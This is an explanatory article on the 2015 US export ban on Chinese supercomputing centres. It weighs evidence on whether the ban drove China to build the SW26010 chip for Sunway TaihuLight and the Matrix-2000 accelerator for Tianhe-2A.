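# The 2015 US supercomputer chip ban and China's Sunway TaihuLight

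## What the United States blocked in 2015, and why

On 18 February 2015, the US Department of Commerce added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send US-controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. The department had already refused the American chip maker Intel a licence to supply processors for Chinese supercomputers. In June 2016, Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in the Chinese city of Wuxi, became the fastest in the world. It displaced Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with American chips (TOP500, 2016), and runs on a Chinese-designed processor, the SW26010.

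Many observers concluded that the US ban led China to make its own chips for the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. Others dispute this. The answer depends partly on exactly what the United States blocked, for whom, and from what date.

### Tianhe-2 and its planned upgrade

A supercomputer joins thousands of processors to work on one problem. Scientists use supercomputers to forecast weather or simulate materials, and governments also use them for weapons research and code breaking. The usual ranking is the TOP500 list, which comes out every June and November. *International HPC Activities*, a set of slides by TOP500 editor Jack Dongarra for a US government committee, explains that the list ranks computers by their speed on LINPACK, a test in which they solve a very large system of linear equations. Speeds at this level are measured in petaflop/s, and one petaflop/s is a thousand trillion arithmetic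 operations per second. A computer's LINPACK score is always lower than its peak performance, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle.

Tianhe-2 took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2013 with 33.86 petaflop/s, nearly twice the score of the American machine Titan in second place. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built it for the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. According to TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), it appeared two years earlier than expected. It held first place for six consecutive lists.

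Tianhe-2 did its calculations on Intel chips. Each of its 16,000 nodes held two Xeon processors, Intel's standard server chips, and three Xeon Phi coprocessors, chips with dozens of simpler cores that take over the heavy calculation. In total, the machine had 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. At roughly 1 teraflop/s (a thousandth of a petaflop/s) each, the Xeon Phis supplied about 48 of the machine's 54.9 petaflop/s of peak performance. NUDT could design the network and cabinets itself, but it could not make the machine much faster without a coprocessor.

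In 2015 NUDT planned to raise the peak to about 110 petaflop/s. Sources disagree about which chips it meant to use:

- TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), taken from an article on the technology site VR World, has the machine doubling in size with "the very same Intel processors and accelerators".
- Dongarra told SC16 (2016), the blog of a supercomputing conference, that the upgrade was to use Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, gives the same account.
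- MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*, which carried a BBC story, refers only to tens of thousands of "new Intel Xeon chips".

The target could fit either account. Twice 54.9 is 109.8, which matches the first account, but NUDT could have reached the same figure with far fewer Knights Landing chips, because each has about three times the peak performance of the older Xeon Phi. On either account, the upgrade depended on Intel.

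The sale would have been large, though perhaps smaller than the "up to $1 billion" suggested in insideHPC's *Feds Restrict Intel Processors in China*. Dongarra puts the total cost of TaihuLight, which was faster than the upgraded Tianhe-2 would have been, at about $280 million, including the building and software.

### From the notice to Intel to the news in April

Intel had sold Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer builders for years. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for certain projects with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that had helped to build Tianhe-2. Intel's statement, printed in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, limits the notice to "specific previously disclosed supercomputer projects", so it did not ban all Xeon sales to China or to Inspur.

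Such notices are an ordinary tool of US export control. Several regulations let the department tell a single exporter that a product it can normally ship freely needs a licence for a particular customer or use. Intel did not name the regulation behind its notice.

Intel applied for a licence, and the department refused. *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* (Clark, 2015), a Wall Street Journal report, dates the refusal to "late last fall", or the last months of 2014, citing Intel's spokesman Chuck Mulloy. The Journal corrected its first version, which said the department had told Intel in August that it would approve the licence. The department had said only that Intel needed one.

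The listing followed on 18 February 2015 in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of new rules, and attracted little attention for seven weeks. VR World broke the story on 7 April. The next day, Cavalotti (2015), in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers*, shared it with a mailing list for people who build computing clusters. By the end of that week, Intel had confirmed the refusal to several news outlets.

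This is why some accounts, such as TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, date the ban to April 2015. The late news also led reporters to treat two separate decisions as one. MyJoyOnline reported that the department announced the refusal of Intel's application in its published notice, but that notice mentions neither Intel nor any application. The refusal came first, under a licence requirement that already applied to Intel, and stopped the Tianhe-2 upgrade. The listing then extended the requirement to every exporter and every product.

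The order of events matters for any claim about a Chinese reaction. If Intel's customers learned of the problem in August 2014, they had 22 months before TaihuLight's debut, rather than 16, or the 14 that an April date would give.

### The text of the listing

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined at times by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove that the organisation has broken any law.

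The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, carried out the committee's decision through a rule, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). The rule names four Chinese institutions, NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It gives its reasons in two sentences: NUDT had used American processors, coprocessors and boards to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and these computers "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". In US export law, the term "nuclear explosive activities" covers the design, development and fabrication of nuclear weapons.

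The bureau published no evidence for this belief and did not identify who was running weapons calculations, on which of the machines, or when. The committee did not answer The Register's questions about its reasons. Tianhe-2's designers had described its work as mostly scientific, such as genome research. Outsiders cannot check the claim, though it is plausible because nuclear powers simulate weapons on supercomputers and NUDT belongs to the Chinese military.

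Exporters now needed a licence to send the four institutions any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The requirement covered ordinary office PCs as well as supercomputer chips. It applied whether the institution was the buyer, the final user or a middleman, and the bureau allowed none of the usual exceptions. The rule took effect on the day it was published, because advance warning would have given the institutions a reason to stock up. Goods already on their way could still be delivered.

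The rule added eleven names to the Entity List but treated the four Chinese institutions more leniently than the other seven, which were people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that the committee tied to the Haqqani Network, a militant group. The bureau set a presumption of denial for those seven, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless there is strong reason to grant it. Applications involving the Chinese institutions were subject to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each one on its merits. Clark's report blurred this difference by quoting a line from the notice that licences are "usually subject to a policy of denial", which describes the Entity List in general and does not apply to the four Chinese institutions.

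"Ban" is a loose word for the listing, but it is probably fair in practice for supercomputer processors. Intel's application had failed even before the listing, and a second one seems unlikely to have fared better. Case-by-case review may have mattered more for everyday goods, since NUDT had about 15,000 students and a strict policy would have restricted their laboratory equipment along with the Xeon Phis.

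*U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015) also counted Nvidia, the American maker of graphics processors, among the companies that could no longer sell to the four centres. But The Register overstated the effect when it concluded that China's supercomputing industry would have to do without American processors. Dongarra's slides show that in June 2016 Chinese sites had about a third of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list, and that 91 percent of all systems on the list used Intel processors, so only about 45 did not. Even if all 45 were Chinese, some 120 Chinese machines on the list still ran on Intel chips. Some of these machines predated the ban, but the ban did not cover most of their owners.

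### Wuxi was not on the list

The 2015 rule does not name the Wuxi centre or the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), which built TaihuLight. It also does not name either of the two institutes that sources credit with its processor. Slides from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT, 2015) show six national supercomputing centres in China, and the committee had selected the three with NUDT machines.

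| National centre | Computer on the NUDT slides | Named in the February 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Tianhe-1A | Yes |
| Changsha | Tianhe-1A | Yes |
| Guangzhou | Tianhe-2 | Yes |
| Shenzhen | Dawning 6000 | No |
| Jinan | ShenWei BlueLight | No |
| Wuxi | a new ShenWei machine | No |

Dongarra describes three Chinese supercomputing efforts: NUDT with its Tianhe machines, the company Sugon (formerly Dawning) with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Jiangnan institute in Wuxi with its ShenWei (also written Sunway) processors. The 2015 listing covered the NUDT effort. The United States did not add Jiangnan to the list until 2019. It added the Wuxi centre in 2021, as ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities* reported.

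Even before then, three other sets of US rules could have limited what Wuxi's designers bought from American companies.

One control covered complete high-performance computers. Since 2006 the United States had measured these by "adjusted peak performance", a weighted sum of the speeds at which a machine's processors do high-precision arithmetic. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the aim was to control specially ordered high-end machines and leave ordinary ones alone. The limit rose as computers improved, and the bureau announced another increase in August 2014, the same month as its notice to Intel. This control would have stopped Wuxi from freely importing a finished American supercomputer, but it was a much weaker obstacle to a laboratory that bought chips and assembled the computer itself, as NUDT had done.

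Another rule dealt with military use in China specifically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic* (2007) required licences for about 20 groups of otherwise uncontrolled products when the exporter knew they were for a military end use. The products included aircraft engines, lasers and navigation systems. Officials reviewed applications case by case, and the stated policy was to encourage sales to civilian customers.

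The rule that mattered most for a chip designer was about microprocessors. Since 2003, exporters had needed a licence to send certain processors to military users in a group of countries that includes China. On 17 December 2014, two months before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014) extended this requirement to any processor, of whatever export category, that handled at least 32 bits at a time and ran at 5 gigaflop/s (5 billion operations per second) or more. One Xeon Phi in Tianhe-2 was about 200 times faster than that. The bureau also added the software and technology for developing and producing such chips. Applications faced a presumption of denial, a harsher standard than the one NUDT got in February.

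Whether this rule covered Wuxi depends on who counts as a "military end user". The definition includes the armed forces, intelligence organisations and any organisation whose work is intended to support military items. Jiangnan looks like a clear case. The law firm Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019) says it is owned by a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff and has a mission to support military modernisation. But that description dates from 2019, and the microprocessor rule applied only if an exporter knew of the military connection, had reason to know of it, or had been told of it by the bureau. An American exporter in 2014 might not have asked whether there was one.

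The buyer's identity is also in some doubt. CIO's *China builds world’s fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* credits Jiangnan with TaihuLight's processors, while Dongarra's slides name the Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center as the supplier. If Jiangnan was the customer, and exporters knew what it was, US law had restricted its access to fast processors since 2003. The 2015 listing would then have changed very little for Jiangnan, and any pressure from US export controls to use a Chinese chip in Wuxi would have begun more than a decade earlier.

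## The argument that the ban pushed China to make its own chips

Sunway TaihuLight was unveiled on 20 June 2016 at a supercomputing conference in Frankfurt. It scored 93 petaflop/s on LINPACK, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016). Each of its 40,960 nodes held one SW26010 processor, for a combined peak of 125 petaflop/s. It drew 15.4 megawatts during the test, less than Tianhe-2 had drawn in its own. On the same TOP500 list, China overtook the United States in number of systems, by 167 to 165.

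*World's Fastest Supercomputer Now Has Chinese Chip Technology* (2016), a Bloomberg story in IndustryWeek, presented TaihuLight as a threat to American dominance in technology. Intel then had about 96 percent of the market for server processors. Supercomputers use few chips, as Bloomberg noted, but supplying the world's fastest machine helps a processor maker win other customers.

Many observers concluded from this success, 16 months after the listing, that the ban had backfired. They reasoned that while Intel would sell to anyone, a Chinese supercomputer builder had little reason to gamble on a domestic chip, which would need new software and might arrive late. The US refusal to grant a licence made the American chip the riskier choice. It also left the money for the Intel order unspent and gave Chinese officials who already wanted a domestic chip industry a good argument for funding one.

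### How much of TaihuLight was Chinese

The argument is stronger if TaihuLight used no foreign technology. Dongarra called it "all Chinese" in slides for a US Energy Department committee in September 2016. The evidence better fits the narrower claim by Guangwen Yang, the director of the Wuxi centre, who told TOP500 that it was China's first number one system "completely based on homegrown processors".

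There is good evidence that the processor is Chinese. The two institutes that sources credit with it are both Chinese, and a national programme for chips and basic software supported the work. Its instruction set, the list of basic commands it can carry out, is called ShenWei-64. Outsiders suspected that it derived from Alpha, an American design of the 1990s. According to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*, Dongarra asked the centre about this and concluded that the chip was not an Alpha variant.

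Less is known about where the chip was made. Dongarra's slides list "Chinese design, fab, and ISA" (a fab is a chip factory, and an ISA is an instruction set) and give a 28-nanometre manufacturing process, but do not name the factory. TOP500 reported that the Shanghai design centre had manufactured the chip, but this is probably a mistake, since design centres do not usually run factories.

The system software is a Chinese adaptation of international work. The operating system, Sunway Raise, is a modified Linux. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016), the Wuxi centre's own description of the machine, says that programmers use a customised version of OpenACC, an open standard for spreading work across many small cores. The engineers still had to adapt the compilers and mathematical libraries to the new processor.

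The "all-domestic" claim is hardest to defend for the network that joins the nodes. TOP500 called the network homegrown. Dongarra told The Next Platform that the centre claimed a custom design, but that the network looked like InfiniBand, a widely used standard for linking servers, and might come from Mellanox, a network equipment maker based in Israel and California. That month, Mellanox announced that its technology connected TaihuLight and credited Dongarra's technical report on the machine with disclosing this first. insideHPC carried the announcement as *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World’s Fastest Supercomputer* (2016). Mellanox's later slides, *TOP500 Supercomputers, November 2017* (2017), list "Mellanox adapter and switch solutions" at Wuxi. Adapters connect each node to the network, and switches direct the traffic.

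The Next Platform's *The Nitty Gritty Of The Sunway Exascale System Network And Storage* suggests that NRCPC licensed Mellanox's technology and built its own variant. That would reconcile the two accounts, since NRCPC could have designed the layout and software of a network that relied on Mellanox chips or designs. Either way, the builders still used at least one foreign supplier. Wuxi was not on the Entity List, and Mellanox advertised the connection.

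The memory and the software used to design the chips were probably foreign too. TaihuLight has 1.3 petabytes of DDR3, an ordinary type of memory, and in 2016 nearly all such memory came from two South Korean companies and one American one. American companies dominated the market for chip-design software. Neither Dongarra nor TOP500 says whose memory or design software the Chinese teams used.

### Who drew the lesson, and in what words

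The argument that the ban would backfire predates TaihuLight's debut. In July 2015, The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* said it had been widely expected that the ban would only speed up Chinese chip design, and concluded that it had. The article based this on an announcement by NUDT and did not mention Wuxi's new chip. Trader (2016), in *Is Chinese 100-Petaflopper Around the Corner?*, made the same argument two months before the debut, saying that the ban had led China to redouble its efforts and that the cancelled Intel deal had freed up the cash to do so.

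When TaihuLight appeared, TOP500 reported that the embargo had prompted China to make a more concerted effort to build its own processors. It added that the embargo had probably not affected TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine "was already set to get the new ShenWei parts". Steve Conway, an analyst at IDC, told CIO that the Chinese "were already determined over time to move to an indigenous processor" and that the ban "accelerates that", but he did not say that the ban had produced TaihuLight's chip.

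Dongarra's slides are the best-known statement of this argument, partly because of their audience. Under the heading "Since the Dept of Commerce Action", he listed an expanded focus on Chinese hardware and software and summed up the attitude as "Anything but from the US". The slide then lists the Jiangnan, NUDT and Sugon development lines and ends with the latest five-year plan, which includes an exascale computer with no US chips. Such a computer reaches an exaflop/s, eight times TaihuLight's peak.

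"Since" in that heading gives the order of events, and the slide contains no evidence that the ban caused them. One of the three lines also does not fit the slogan. Dongarra wrote "AMD? new processors" beside Sugon's name, and AMD is an American company. A year later, The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) described Sugon's planned machine as a joint design with AMD, using licensed AMD technology. China was still willing to use American designs where it could get them, at least for one of its three options.

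The Wuxi centre's leaders did not say that they had beaten an embargo, although they had an obvious chance to. When Yang presented the machine to TOP500, he spoke only of China's progress in designing and manufacturing large computers. Fu and colleagues also leave out the embargo in the introduction to the centre's own paper. They credit the 863 Program, a long-running state fund for high technology, and call TaihuLight the successor of an earlier Sunway machine. The centre's leaders may have had diplomatic reasons for not mentioning the ban, so their silence is only weak evidence that it played no part.

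Later accounts dropped the qualifications. Asian Scientist's *The Race To Exascale* (2019) reported that the ban "is largely considered to have backfired" by speeding up the development of domestic chips, and cited TaihuLight, which came "just one year after", as the example. Chinese state media now make the claim most strongly. In June 2026, after a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place, Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) said that sanctions "have instead become a catalyst for innovation". Global Times' *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world’s top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026) said that the restrictions had "compelled" the industry to end its foreign dependencies.

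Both outlets have an interest in persuading Washington that controls are futile. They were also writing about a machine whose development began in 2023, after several more rounds of US controls, so their claim is weak evidence about the effect of the 2015 listing.

### The better case: Tianhe-2A

NUDT's case supports the argument much better than Wuxi's does. NUDT was on the list, had planned to buy an American chip, and built a replacement after the refusal. One of its leaders also explained this sequence publicly while it was happening.

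Yutong Lu, the deputy chief designer of Tianhe-2, said in a July 2015 interview for Scientific Computing World's *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer* that the Chinese side learned of the embargo in late September or early October 2014, when Intel stopped providing support. This was about 20 months before TaihuLight's debut, slightly less warning than the August notice to Intel would suggest. Losing Intel's support was itself a setback, because Tianhe-2 used first-generation Xeon Phis, which were unstable, and Intel's engineers had been helping NUDT fix them.

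By then NUDT had improved the network and had enough Xeon processors for the upgrade, so it lacked only the new Xeon Phi cards. Lu's figures also make it much more likely that NUDT had planned to buy the newer Knights Landing chips than the old Xeon Phis. The upgraded machine was to reach 100 petaflop/s with about 18,000 nodes, so each node needed roughly 5 teraflop/s from its coprocessors. That would have required five of the old Xeon Phis per node but only two Knights Landing chips.

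NUDT instead used a chip it had developed itself, a digital signal processor (DSP) of the kind common in radar and communications. It adapted this chip into an accelerator called Matrix-2000, or the "China Accelerator", which Lu announced at the July 2015 conference in Frankfurt. Because the chip was new, NUDT also had to write an operating system, a compiler, a driver and two libraries for it.

No published account gives the date when NUDT started work on the chip. The Next Platform argued in 2015 that a chip due in a working supercomputer within a year must already have gone through development and testing. WikiChip's online reference page *Matrix-2000* also states that NUDT was planning the chip before the ban and then sped up the work. But Dongarra, in a 2017 report quoted in HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017), wrote that NUDT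 took about two years after the embargo to design and implement the replacement. Satoshi Matsuoka, a Japanese supercomputer designer who toured the machine, also reported that it took a little over two years to go from design to finished board, according to insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017).

NUDT may have changed the design along the way. The cores Lu described in 2015 were typical of digital signal processors (DSPs), in which software bundles several instructions to run together. The finished chip had 128 fairly conventional cores with added units for arithmetic on long rows of numbers, and The Next Platform questioned in 2017 why anyone had called it a DSP. If NUDT started again from a different core in 2015, that would explain both the two-year figure and the missed deadline.

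The upgrade fell behind twice:

| | Plan with Intel chips | Plan of July 2015 | Machine of September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Knights Landing | Matrix-2000 | Matrix-2000 |
| Expected completion | End of 2015 | 2016 | November 2017 |
| Peak, petaflop/s | About 110 | About 100 | 94.97 |
| Accelerator's memory | Fast memory in the chip's package, plus ordinary memory | High-bandwidth memory | Ordinary DDR4 |

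The upgraded Tianhe-2A had still not appeared in January 2017, according to Feldman (2017) in *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*. When NUDT presented it that September, a quarter of the upgrade was in place. The name Tianhe-2A does not show when the upgrade happened, because TOP500 (2015) already used it for the old Intel machine. The upgraded machine's first LINPACK score was published in the June 2018 TOP500 list, which ranked the machine fourth with 61.4 petaflop/s.

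The 35,584 Matrix-2000 accelerators, each with a peak of 2.46 teraflop/s, supplied about 87 of the machine's 95 petaflop/s. The other 8 came from an equal number of Intel Xeons, which NUDT already owned and kept. NUDT therefore replaced only the part that the United States had withheld. The Chinese told Dongarra that the new chip was made in China, but they did not want the manufacturing process disclosed.

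Sources disagree about how well NUDT's replacement chip, the Matrix-2000, compared with Knights Landing. Dongarra rated them about level and called this "an impressive result" for such a short time. WikiChip describes the Matrix-2000 as "not nearly as powerful". Dongarra's slides from 2016 give Knights Landing a peak of up to 3.46 teraflop/s, about 40 percent more than the Matrix-2000. The gap in memory speed was wider. Matsuoka reported that the Matrix-2000 could move 96 gigabytes a second, while Knights Landing could move about 490 from its fast memory. This made the Matrix-2000 a poor substitute for programs that depend on moving data. It was not a clear improvement even on the Xeon Phis already in the machine. Its peak was more than twice theirs, but Xeon Phis of that generation could move up to 181 gigabytes a second, according to Dongarra's slides.

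### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the ban can treat the same history as a success, because the listing's stated purpose was to keep American chips out of machines that the US government linked to nuclear weapons work, not to stop China from designing processors. The ban delayed NUDT by roughly two years, since an upgrade due at the end of 2015 was not complete by September 2017, and NUDT ended up with a slower machine than it had planned. Its engineers also spent those years rebuilding something they could have bought. TOP500 wrote at TaihuLight's debut that, with Intel's chips, Tianhe-2 would probably have approached 100 petaflop/s "well before the Wuxi system came online".

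The two-year figure is probably too high, because Knights Landing was not widely available at the end of 2015. In June 2016 The Next Platform expected supercomputers with the chip to start appearing that November. One of them, Japan's Oakforest-PACS, was scheduled to start with about 410 nodes in October 2016 and run in full from December, according to Dongarra's slides. Even with a licence, NUDT might not have finished its upgrade before the second half of 2016. If so, the ban delayed the upgrade by between one and two years, and TaihuLight might have reached first place before an Intel-based Tianhe-2A was ready.

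The delay also affected only one site. Tianhe-2 kept running at its old speed throughout, and from June 2016 China had a faster machine in Wuxi. Weapons scientists who wanted more computing power could in principle have moved their work there, although they would have had to rewrite their programs for an unfamiliar chip. Nothing public shows whether they did.

NUDT's gains from the ban are harder to measure than its losses. In 2015 Lu described the accelerator only as "a solution" to the embargo and said that turning it into a commercial product would take a long time. But Lu also said that NUDT's next system would replace the Intel processors with domestic ones. Eleven years later, Lu was the chief designer of LineShine, which runs entirely on Chinese processors (Dongarra 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*).

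## The evidence that the Wuxi chip was designed before the ban

NUDT built a replacement after it lost its Intel chips. On the opposing view, Wuxi's designers were already well into their work on the SW26010 when the United States refused Intel's licence, and the chip would have appeared at about the same time without the ban.

The Commerce Department sent its notice to Intel in August 2014. *Independent & Controllable “Sunway TaihuLight” Crowned as World’s Fastest Supercomputer* (2016), from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, puts the machine's installation at the end of 2015. If the SW26010 was a response to the notice, its designers had about 16 months to conceive the chip and have more than 40,000 of them working. If it was a response to the February 2015 listing, which did not name Wuxi, they had ten months.

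### From the SW1600 to the SW26010

China had built a supercomputer on Sunway processors once before. In 2011 the national centre in Jinan unveiled Sunway BlueLight, with 8,704 SW1600 processors of 16 cores each and a peak of 1.07 petaflop/s. Computerworld reported that the chips came from a national design centre in Shanghai, the same one the ministry credits with the SW26010. NRCPC built both BlueLight and TaihuLight.

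The US government knew about the Sunway line before the 2015 ban. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, list the Jinan machine as "being tested" in August 2011, with an "Alpha-enhanced ShenWei" processor.

In *Shenwei-26010* (2021), the chip's designers say they developed the SW26010 from the SW1600. But the SW26010's peak speed is roughly 25 times that of each SW1600 in BlueLight (about 123 gigaflop/s). BlueLight therefore shows that these institutions could design a supercomputer processor by 2011, but not that they had started on the SW26010.

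Two state programmes paid for the work. The 863 Program, begun in March 1986, funded the computers. Depei Qian, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, presented its plans at conferences for years. Qian (2010), in *HPC-related R&D in 863 Program*, gives its budget for supercomputers and the network linking them as 940 million yuan for 2006 to 2010, plus matching money from other sources. That budget included a petaflop/s machine for Jinan.

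The second programme, HeGaoJi, funded the SW26010 itself, according to the ministry. HeGaoJi is short for the Chinese words for core electronic devices, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software.

### How the chip works

The SW26010's unusual design makes it easy to recognise in earlier papers. Tianhe-2 and many other supercomputers of the time paired ordinary processors with separate accelerator chips. The SW26010 combines the two on one chip, where both kinds of core share main memory.

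Fu and colleagues describe four groups of cores, with an on-chip network connecting the groups. Each group has one management core, 64 computing cores in an 8 by 8 grid, and a controller for its own part of the main memory.

The management core is a complete processor core. It runs the operating system and the parts of a program that cannot be split up, and passes heavy calculations to the 64 computing cores. These are much simpler and cannot, for example, respond to interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another. Leaving out such functions makes room for more arithmetic.

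Most processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, small fast memories that the hardware fills automatically. Each computing core in the SW26010 instead has 64 kilobytes of scratchpad memory, which the program has to fill and empty. This makes more work for programmers, but the designers did not need the complicated circuits that would keep 256 data caches consistent. The chip can also fetch the next block of data into the scratchpad while the core is calculating with the last one.

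A computing core in the SW26010 can also send the contents of its registers, the small, fast storage that holds the numbers it is working on, directly across the grid to another core in its group. In most chips, a core shares a number by writing it to a cache or to memory, where another core reads it. Direct transfer lets one core fetch a block of data and broadcast it along its row, so the others don't have to fetch it again. The chip needs this because its main memory is slow relative to its arithmetic speed.

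The chip's peak performance follows from this design. A computing core can work on four 64-bit numbers at once, and a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, so it completes eight operations per cycle. At 1.45 billion cycles a second, that makes 11.6 gigaflop/s. A management core reaches 23.2 because it has two arithmetic pipelines, as Rupp explains in a technical breakdown of the chip. The totals are:

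- 256 computing cores at 11.6 gigaflop/s: 2,969.6 gigaflop/s
- 4 management cores at 23.2 gigaflop/s: 92.8 gigaflop/s
- one chip: 3,062.4 gigaflop/s, or 3.06 teraflop/s
- 40,960 chips: 125.4 petaflop/s

The designers' paper gives a slightly higher peak of 3.168 teraflop/s per chip, because it assumes 1.5 billion cycles a second.

### Two papers from Wuxi

Fang Zheng, a doctoral student at a state computing laboratory in Wuxi, was the lead author of two papers that describe nearly the same chip.

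The English paper is *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015). The journal received it on 13 November 2013 and a revised version on 7 October 2014, then printed it in January 2015, a month before the listing. The team had built a test version of the processor from 374 programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can rewire to imitate a new design. It had four management cores and 256 computing cores in four 8 by 8 grids, with scratchpads and register messages.

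The test version ran at 2.6 million cycles a second, several hundred times slower than a real chip would. But it reproduced the design's behavior cycle by cycle, so the team could project the speed of a finished chip. At a billion cycles a second, they expected the chip to reach 940 of its peak 1,000 gigaflop/s on matrix multiplication, the main work in LINPACK. Register messages allow a larger pool of shared data, and together they cut traffic to main memory to an eighth.

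Zheng and colleagues had also finished a test chip's physical layout, the detailed plan that a factory works from. They had not yet had the chip made but planned to use a shared production run, in which several customers try out small numbers of chips.

*一种面向高性能计算的自主众核处理器结构* ("A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing"; 郑, 许 and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team had completed the design of a prototype chip with a peak above 1 teraflop/s. Zheng (郑) wrote the paper with two co-authors from NRCPC and two from the Wuxi laboratory. The journal received it on 9 October 2014 and accepted it on 10 November.

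According to this paper's English abstract, the prototype reached that speed "during experimental tests", which would mean that a physical chip existed. This is probably a loose translation, since the Chinese text reports only a finished design and tests on programmable chips, which matches the other paper from two days earlier.

Neither paper mentions TaihuLight, but both acknowledge grants from the 863 Program and HeGaoJi, the two programmes that later paid for TaihuLight and its chip. Fu and colleagues also cite Zheng's English paper when they describe the general architecture of the SW26010.

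The origin of the instruction set is disputed. Dongarra concluded that the chip was not an Alpha variant, and the designers called the instruction set original in a 2021 paper. But in the English paper, Zheng and colleagues themselves described the prototype's basic instructions as "Alpha-like". The designers may well have written their own instruction set with Alpha as a model.

The prototype was much slower than the final chip:

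| | Prototype design, October 2014 | SW26010 in TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|
| Management and computing cores | 4 + 256 | 4 + 256 |
| Manufacturing process | 40 nanometres | 28 nanometres |
| Cycles per second | 1 billion | 1.45 billion |
| Peak, gigaflop/s | About 1,000 | 3,062 |
| Scratchpad per computing core | 32 kilobytes | 64 kilobytes |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 102 | 137 |
| Chip area, square millimetres | About 400 | Over 500 |

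Two changes account for almost all of the gain in speed. Judging by the prototype's figures, each of its computing cores did four operations per cycle, while each core in the final chip does eight. The clock is also 45 percent faster, and the two changes together give a factor of 2.9.

### What the dates prove

The paper was submitted in November 2013, so the team was writing about this architecture nine months before the notice to Intel. The date does not show how far the work had got, because the team could have added results when revising the paper. But most of the text probably dates from 2013. None of the paper's 53 references is later than December 2012, and the team compared the design with an Intel processor from 2010 and an Nvidia one from 2011, which would have been odd choices for a paper begun in late 2014.

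The test version and the finished layout existed by the revision date of 7 October 2014, about two months after the notice to Intel. If Lu is right that the Chinese side learned of the embargo in late September or early October, Zheng's team could have known about it for perhaps two weeks. Even two months is too short to design a 260-core processor, build a working imitation of it from 374 chips and complete a layout. Zheng and colleagues also describe the architecture as the result of many years of their team's work.

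The architecture therefore predates the ban. The evidence about the final chip is weaker, because no published paper dates the decision to double the arithmetic in each core or to move to the 28-nanometre process. The designers could in principle have made both decisions in response to the notice.

The schedule makes this unlikely. Fu and colleagues wrote in mid-2016 that programmers had started work on a pilot system "around a year ago". If that system used SW26010s, the first chips existed by about the middle of 2015. A factory needs several months to make such a chip, so the designers would have had to finish the layout around the start of that year, only months after the notice. Fu and colleagues do not say which chips the pilot used, and it may have used an earlier prototype. Even then, the designers had to finish the layout early enough for the factory to make chips for the whole machine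 by the end of 2015.

NUDT did have to replace an American chip after the notice. Although it may have had earlier work of its own to build on, it had only a quarter of its upgrade in place by September 2017. If the SW26010 had been a response to the same notice, Wuxi's designers would have had to finish a larger and faster chip in well under half that time.

### The plan for a 100-petaflop machine

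A chip design does not guarantee a supercomputer, so the date China decided to build a machine of TaihuLight's size also matters. China had apparently not decided by August 2010, when Qian's slides listed high-end computing for the next five years as "still pending", with "Goals?" and "Demands?" underneath.

By 2012, the Chinese government was aiming for supercomputer speeds of 100 petaflop/s in 2015 and an exaflop/s in 2018 under the 863 Program, according to TechCentral.ie's *100-petaflop supercomputer being built by China*. The article also said that China, which had relied largely on American chips, could gradually move to its own.

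Qian (2016), in *China’s HPC development in the next 5 years*, confirms that 100-petaflop computers were an aim of the 863 project that ran until 2016, and names Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight as the two machines the project developed. However, these slides date from after TaihuLight's debut and do not show that planners had a Sunway machine in mind from the start.

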